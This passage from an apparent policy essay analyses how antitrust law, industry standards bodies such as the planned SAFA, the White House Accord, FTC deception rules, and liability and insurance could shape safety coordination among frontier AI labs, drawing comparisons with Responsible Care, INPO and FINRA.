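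Antitrust law can also discourage closer ties between labs that might make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that have a stake in each other's success skip fewer safety precautions. Competition authorities are wary of such stakes because a company gains less by beating a rival it partly owns. Some ties of this kind already exist. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI.

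### What labs can do to reduce the legal risk

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) gives some protection to joint research. If a project qualifies, courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than the usual triple. Companies may also recover their legal fees. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify, since the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. Qualifying does not make a project legal, though, and the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. It could therefore help labs agree on common tests but not on a slowdown.

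A hypothetical example shows why the limit on damages matters. Suppose a joint testing programme would prevent accidents costing 10 billion dollars, of which the labs would bear 3 percent, or 300 million. Customers sue, claiming that the programme made them pay 2 billion dollars more in total, and they have a 10 percent chance of winning. With triple damages, the labs' expected bill is 600 million dollars, so they drop the programme. If they owe only actual losses, the expected bill is 200 million and they go ahead. The labs are easy to deter because they weigh the legal risk against their own benefit of 300 million dollars, not the full 10 billion.

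Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department explains how it would apply antitrust law to it. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely, but it does not change the law. State attorneys general and private customers can still sue, although a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive. The letter also offers little protection if the labs later depart from the plan. That could be a serious limitation for an agreed slowdown, whose terms would have to change as models improved.

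### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

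Their evidence is largely public. They argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when the leaders of rival labs endorsed the essay. They also say talks began months earlier, and point to the July petition by lab employees. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That argument closely follows the reasoning in the *Professional Engineers* case.

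The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement existed. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", but the specific promise in his post was to admit independent evaluators, which does not by itself limit what OpenAI builds. None of the public statements set a speed, a date or a penalty. Amodei also asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he did not think the companies were already free to make a deal. The July petition mainly asked for government action, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may make such requests, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

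The plaintiffs may find it even harder to show that an agreement harmed subscribers. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so they would have to separate the effects of an agreement from those of independent decisions. For instance, the August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came before the essay, and Google kept releasing models after it.

Other facts help the plaintiffs, including Altman's remark that labs need not wait for an exemption. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. If a court found that those talks had produced an agreement to slow down, it might hold the agreement illegal per se, without letting the companies argue that it made people safer. However, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying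 a Bloomberg report, describes the talks as being about safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown.

The companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September, the day after the filing. Reports from that week cover only the complaint, so it is unclear how the companies will defend themselves. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could escape human control if powerful companies governed its safety through "private self-serving agreements". Many supporters of regulation would agree with him.

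### The Banks–Schiff provision and the missing guidelines

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from American ones. Agreements to share information already carry the least antitrust risk, and the exemption would reduce it further. As described, it would not let labs agree on a release threshold or a slowdown.

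Accounts differ on how far the provision got. In mid-September, Asianet Newsable reported that Bloomberg had cited one unnamed person as saying the provision was already in the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" an exemption in the bill earlier in the year, which suggests that it was no longer secure. By late November, Congress had still not passed the bill, although lawmakers hoped to do so by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so it was still uncertain whether the provision would become law.

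The Justice Department and the FTC have been slow to replace their guidance on collaborations between competitors. Their general guidelines, issued in 2000, included "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, and they later extended the deadline to 21 May, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

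In one submission, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a market-share threshold of 25 percent for research collaborations. A safety zone with that limit might not help the frontier labs much, because an agreement that included most of them would probably exceed it.

The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. The department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but it advises companies on how to manage their AI systems and comply with existing law, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026). She does not mention agreements between competitors.

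### Exemption, guidance or existing law

Supporters of an exemption argue that uncertainty about antitrust law alone can stop useful cooperation. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Felstead would also amend the NCRPA to allow limits on output if labs could show that the limits reduced risk. The process would be public, temporary and open to review. Unlike agency guidance, a statute can protect labs from private lawsuits.

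Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thinks AI companies are asking for barriers against new competitors, and he compared this to "moat digging" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse. The companies' motives may be mixed, but the concern is reasonable. Even if the leading labs sincerely wanted to be safe, an exemption that let them set common thresholds could help them exclude challengers.

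Two officials from the previous administration largely agreed with Ferguson. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, argued that existing laws cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law already allows genuine work on safety and security. Kanter is right that a lab can refuse on its own to release a dangerous model. However, this doesn't help a lab that wants to be cautious but expects to lose its customers to a less careful rival.

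Lehane also said that OpenAI did not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, and compared this work with cooperation between airlines. The comparison supports sharing information about faults, but it is a much weaker argument for a slowdown, since airlines can warn each other about a faulty part without agreeing to fly less.

Woodward was more open to new guidance and offered to meet any frontier lab that had a concern. In mid-September he said none had asked, Perfil reported in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

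Guidance was also the most popular choice among the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance, review letters or FTC advisory opinions would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that agencies should not weigh safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. A third thought the labs had shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or say how many took each side, so their answers are more useful for understanding the arguments than for estimating how many antitrust lawyers hold each view.

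One panellist preferred guidance partly because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. That is also a weakness, as companies found in December 2024. Guidance can only describe how the agencies intend to use their powers, so it cannot create an exemption or stop customers from suing, as four did in September.

The best choice therefore depends on what the labs want to agree on. Clear guidance would probably be enough for agreements on threat data and common tests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for safety work than the debate suggests. A firm slowdown pact would need an act of Congress to be reasonably secure. Congress could permit such a pact, or it could require labs to stop at a dangerous threshold. Felstead points out that a requirement would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not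 a conspiracy. It would also take the choice of threshold away from the companies.

### Competition law in the European Union

A US exemption would not protect labs from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and regulators do not have to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that evidence of concerted practices or information exchanges can be enough. Private calls between labs could therefore be risky even if nobody signed anything. US courts can also infer an agreement from what companies do, so US and EU law differ in degree on this point.

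EU law is more explicit about when benefits can justify a restriction. Article 101(3) allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. Joint safety research could fit these conditions fairly well, especially if each lab contributes skills the others lack. A slowdown would be harder to justify because it delays technical progress and because many of the people it protects may never use the labs' products.

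## Industry bodies that set and enforce standards

Even where the law lets labs cooperate, someone has to write the rules, check that everyone follows them and respond to breaches. Two labs can do this themselves, but six would need 15 separate deals to cover every pair, and each lab might have to prepare its models for five different sets of tests. A standing body can replace these deals with one set of rules and one inspection per lab.

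An industry body can also notice more than any pair of labs. Suppose lab B sees something odd in lab A's test results, and lab C hears from a former employee of A that A skipped a precaution. B and C might each know too little to accuse A, but a body that receives both reports might know enough. Labs already pool information this way to catch companies that copy their models.

Members can also punish a breach together. Suppose, with invented figures, that lab A gains 10 by skipping a precaution. Under a two-lab deal, its partner has a 25 percent chance of noticing and can withdraw cooperation worth 4, so A expects to lose only 1. In a body of six, pooled reports raise the chance of detection to 60 percent, and the other five labs can withdraw cooperation worth 20. A then expects to lose 12, which is more than it gains. A body with its own budget also helps with a problem in Han and colleagues'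 model, where some developers keep their pledge but leave the punishing to others. Members would still need legal advice before excluding a rival, because a joint boycott can breach antitrust law.

But better enforcement doesn't change which rules the members want. If four labs together bear 12 percent of a loss, a body that serves only their interests will reject the same precautions the labs would leave out of a pact. It can require more only if someone outside the membership has power over it.

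### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations, sometimes centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight "design principles" that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Those on monitoring, sanctions and recognition by the state are most relevant to labs.

In the lasting arrangements, monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and they often gain by doing the job well. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared mountain pasture as they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half the fines. An auditor whom a lab hires and can dismiss has nearly the opposite incentive.

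Sanctions start small and rise with the seriousness and number of offences. A small first penalty shows the offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones obeying. A lab that files an incident report late might get a private warning the first time and a public notice the second. A lab that refuses to admit auditors might lose its safety certificate. If expulsion were the only penalty, members would probably hesitate to use it, and labs would have good reason to hide minor faults.

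Governments also have to recognise the users' right to make their own rules. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a rule can go to the authorities and have it overturned. Another of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. This is relevant to the complaint that leading labs write standards for everybody else.

Ostrom limited her study to cases where users could seriously harm one another but not cause major harm to outsiders. Villagers who overgraze a pasture ruin their own pasture, so together they bear nearly all of the loss. Her principles are therefore good evidence about how labs could keep rules that protect themselves, but much weaker evidence that labs would choose adequate rules on pandemics, which would mostly harm outsiders.

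### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members and checks compliance, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms.

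Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly fund. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests so that labs couldn't train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped it would be operating before the end of the year.

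Reports differ on how far the plan has got. The companies have confirmed they are working on a standards body but have not announced its launch. An OpenAI spokesperson said on 15 September that talks with Anthropic and Google had been under way since Hassabis published his proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote that the company would build a voluntary scheme "with or without government support". The name SAFA and the timetable come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no sign of a launch by early December, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

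SAFA would set guidelines for reporting incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define how labs' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. That could be valuable, because nobody can check whether a lab has kept a vague promise. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

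The companies have not settled whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Some people in the SAFA working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

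A second tester could catch faults that CAISI misses, but it could also weaken CAISI if labs came to prefer the tester they pay for. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should strengthen CAISI. Lehane likewise said that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards.

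SAFA would start without federal oversight, which is its largest departure from Hassabis's design. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that in July the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

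That condition gives opponents a veto. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea in a phone call, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. House Speaker Mike Johnson then cited the companies' lack of consensus as a reason for them to work out standards with the government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would prefer a stronger regulator from the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal, a federal agency that could block a model's release immediately, to the Federal Aviation Administration.

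### Whether SAFA would favour its founders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them.

Hassabis's design partly addresses this. It would exempt models below the frontier, sparing start-ups and universities the cost of testing. Any organisation whose models met the benchmarks would count as a frontier lab, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body's founders would therefore bear most of the cost at first.

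Problems arise when a challenger catches up, because it would have to meet standards that its rivals wrote, using tests that they helped develop on their own models. SAFA would also decide which models counted as frontier. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, says that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could cover them later. The membership rules were still undecided, and some people in the industry feared that open-source developers would find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

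Whether this favours incumbents depends on details that could still change. Separate votes for developers outside the founding group would reduce the risk, as would a right of appeal to someone other than the founders. Federal oversight could provide that appeal, as it does in finance, but SAFA currently has no such oversight.

### The White House Accord

The government chose a looser arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which National Law Review describes. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and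 ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether the public will see the results, and no federal agency supervises compliance. This probably helps explain why Meta could sign it while opposing common standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's view that each company should take responsibility for its own products. The Accord fits that view fairly well because each signatory chooses its own controls and auditor.

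On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced a timetable, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. Each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

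These dates are an improvement because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But a company could meet every deadline with an undemanding auditor and low minimum standards, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the auditor was any good. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and a law could set the missing standards.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

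A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes it publicly. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC could therefore punish labs that break the Accord, because they committed to it publicly.

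The FTC has often done this with promises about privacy. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users by sharing information it had told them they could keep private. Facebook accepted an order on its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A lab that broke the Accord might similarly face an order first, and a large fine only if it then violated the order.

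If a lab told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls, when the auditor had seen only a slide presentation, the deception case against it would be fairly strong. The statement is specific and false, and business customers might rely on it. A case about the board committee would be weaker, because a company that says it "will aim" to hold a meeting has promised very little. Deception law discourages labs from lying about their safety work but doesn't require them to do any, so a lab can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

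The FTC is already investigating AI companies. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. According to Axios, it concerns AI safety and had been under way for weeks, so it can't have begun as an attempt to enforce the Accord, which was then a day old. The existence of an investigation also doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

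The Cato Institute warns that relying on the FTC could let the government punish companies it dislikes with little justification, because the Accord does not define "robust" controls or limit the penalties for lacking them. The institute also asks what would happen to a new frontier lab that never signed. The FTC could not accuse that lab of deceiving people by breaking the Accord, because the lab never promised to follow it.

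### How well companies have kept earlier commitments

AI companies readily sign voluntary commitments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies backed the Paris call of November, three more than Libnanews reported. Google and Meta were not among the ten. On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, where executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others were present. The principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they aren't designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

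The most systematic check on such promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as outside testing, security and research into social risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

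The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security would score nothing if it never described its security publicly, and there are good reasons to keep security details secret. So the 17 percent doesn't prove that security was poor. It does show that the public couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept the promise, which is nearly as serious a problem for a scheme that depends on reputation.

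Evidence since then is more scattered. Anthropic's promise to pause did not last, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both at least partly kept their promises to embed evaluators. The companies seem to be better at keeping promises that are specific and that an outside organisation is ready to check.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. American companies responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that their main trade association made a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, but for more than a decade the association did not require outside inspectors to certify that they did.

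King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic emissions that factories must report, to follow about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

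This comparison can't completely rule out that members would have done even worse without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to address this by adjusting statistically for differences between companies that join and those that don't. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year. Perhaps the programme's good reputation reduced the pressure on members from neighbours and regulators.

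The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. The programme was largely the same in both cases, as was the lack of outside certification, so weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation for the failure on pollution. Who bears the losses may explain much of the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm people who live nearby.

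### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors, who include staff on loan from other utilities, regularly visit and grade every plant. The grades are confidential, but INPO reveals them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, which puts peer pressure on those whose plants perform poorly.

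Rees (1994) called his study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other* because each utility's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. After Three Mile Island, the operators expected that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Each therefore stood to lose heavily from the others' carelessness and had good reason to demand high standards.

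Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not make the changes INPO wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter about its management, and the most senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the company's leaders could see what the NRC would do if they ignored it.

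Insurance gave INPO another way to put pressure on utilities. The utilities' jointly owned insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a utility pays for a bad inspection even if nothing has gone wrong. This resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found, since a higher premium is a much smaller penalty than an NRC shutdown.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the years after INPO began its work. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because most utilities of the time had regional monopolies and lost no customers by teaching each other how to run a reactor more safely. A frontier lab that shares what it has learned may be helping a competitor.

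### FINRA's legal backing

A private body can also work among close competitors, as FINRA does. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them and looks for market manipulation. Its members' fees pay for this work (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It can fine firms, and it can suspend brokers or bar them from the industry.

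Federal law makes these penalties effective by requiring almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm can't escape a rule by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions, which gives smaller firms some protection against rules that suit their larger rivals. In 2024 a federal appeals court suggested that FINRA's power might depend on this supervision. It found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC could review the decision.

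An inspector with legal backing can still be incompetent. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades, but neither body nor the SEC uncovered his enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008. AI evaluators have a harder task than auditors looking for missing money, because they don't yet agree on which tests would reveal a dangerous model.

### What the effective bodies had in common

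A public regulator could act against firms that ignored INPO or FINRA. Both bodies had inspectors who did not depend on any single firm's goodwill, and penalties of varying severity. Responsible Care had none of these features in the years King and Lenox studied. A member could neglect its promises on pollution, keep the reputation that came with membership and expect few consequences.

Whether membership is compulsory seems to matter less than how much a firm loses by staying out. No law required utilities to join INPO, but a utility outside it would have had trouble with its insurer and drawn more attention from the NRC. By contrast, Meta could stay out of SAFA and lose very little. The government could change that without writing detailed technical rules, for instance by buying AI systems only from members.

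Three industries are a small sample, and researchers compared members with similar non-members only for Responsible Care. Its mixed results are still the best guide to what SAFA might achieve as currently planned. The founders all suffer when one lab's agents break out of a test, so even a body with modest powers could improve how they contain their models. On biological misuse, where nearly all the victims would be people outside the labs, SAFA would lack the regulatory backing that the NRC gave INPO and the SEC gives FINRA, and its members would have much less reason of their own to set a demanding standard.

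## Liability and insurance for harm to outsiders

An industry body run by labs has little reason to protect strangers from a pandemic, but the threat of lawsuits could give it one. If victims can make labs pay for the damage their models do, that damage becomes the labs' loss. In the earlier example, four labs that bore 12 percent of a loss of 100 turned down a precaution costing 40, but they would adopt it if victims could recover the whole loss from them.

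Liability falls between private agreement and detailed regulation. The state provides courts and a right to sue, but labs still choose their own precautions and bargain over them with customers, suppliers and each other. For example, a lab that expects to pay for damage from attacks made with its model might sell it only to companies that agree to monitor their own users. Millions of outsiders don't have to take part in this bargaining, because the prospect of their lawsuits already affects what labs will agree to.

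### Strict liability and negligence

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes two basic liability rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require.

In simple cases, strict liability and negligence both lead firms to take the right amount of care. Suppose a firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Under strict liability, the firm minimises x + p(x)h, which is also the total cost to society. Under negligence, courts can require the level of x that minimises the same sum, and the firm will meet that standard to avoid paying damages.

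Negligence can allow more risky activity than strict liability. Suppose a new AI product would earn $2.5 million, and proper care would cost $1 million and still leave $2 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the lab expects to pay $3 million, so it doesn't sell the product. Under negligence, it pays only for the care, so it sells the product even though society loses $500,000 overall. Shavell notes that the same problem affects any decision that courts find hard to judge, including research and development. A court can judge whether a lab tested its model properly much more easily than whether the lab should have built it.

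Courts usually apply a negligence rule and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Extending strict liability to AI in general could be expensive. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health or other insurance, so customers would pay for duplicate cover through higher prices. This objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, which people's own policies are much less likely to cover in full.

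### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Liability is more attractive when firms know more than the state about the risk and how to reduce it. It works less well when a firm could not pay for all the harm, or when victims might not sue. The fourth factor is administrative cost. Courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must also inspect firms that never have an accident. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell's later article cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

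Liability does well on all four tests when the harm comes from an ordinary product fault. Suppose an AI tool prints the wrong dose on a pharmacy label and a patient falls ill. The developer knows the software better than any official does and can afford the damages. The patient has good reason to sue and can use the label as evidence. Letting courts handle the occasional accident is likely to cost less than having inspectors approve every such tool.

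Liability is harder to apply to a cyberattack made with a model. Suppose a criminal uses one to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital. The lab knows its own safeguards, though security agencies may know more about attackers, and a large lab could pay for the damage. The main difficulty is bringing the case, because the victim may never find out that the attacker used AI, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. If a lab has to pay in only a fraction q of cases, Shavell's remedy is to raise damages from the harm, h, to h/q. If victims can identify the lab in one attack out of 20, it would owe $100 million for a $5 million loss. A court would first have to hold the lab responsible for someone else's crime, and then estimate how many attacks nobody had traced. Administrative costs would also be high, because each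 case would need a technical investigation.

For a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, the tests mostly favour regulation. The lab may understand its model best, but the government may have secret intelligence about biological weapons, and neither has much data on how often such disasters happen. No lab could pay for millions of deaths. Many victims would be dead, and the survivors might be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Liability saves administrative costs because the money is spent only after harm occurs, but that saving would be very small compared with the loss.

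These tests allow liability and regulation to be used together for the same risk. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), shows that using both is generally better. Regulators lack perfect information, while firms take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A rule can therefore set a minimum, and liability can encourage a lab to take further precautions that the regulator did not know about.

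### When a lab cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Even a very valuable lab could be judgment-proof for a large enough disaster. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the lab can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. If a $5 billion precaution would remove the risk, society should want the lab to take it, but the lab will reject it because it would save the lab at most $1 billion.

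The lab has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose another precaution would leave the probability unchanged but reduce the harm from 10 trillion dollars to 2 trillion. That would save society 8 billion dollars in expectation, but the lab would save nothing because it would be bankrupt either way.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a claim of 20 billion dollars, which Trout takes to be roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it but that many AI start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at 300 billion dollars. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion dollars, so it could probably now raise enough to pay such a claim. But much of a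 lab's value lies in its staff and its investors' hopes, and after a disaster it could lose both before victims were paid.

Fear of bankruptcy can make owners more careful than this arithmetic suggests, because they would also lose the company's future profits. (The 1 trillion in the example already includes these profits if it is the lab's market value.) Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm may take even more care than one that could pay in full if its main threat is an accident, but takes less if its main threat is running out of money through poor sales. A start-up that needs fast growth to keep its investors is probably closer to the second case.

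Shavell lists several remedies, including minimum asset requirements, criminal penalties, safety regulation, and making a solvent party with some control over the firm pay its debts. A minimum asset requirement could keep companies with very few assets out of the business, but no company could hold $10 trillion in reserve.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

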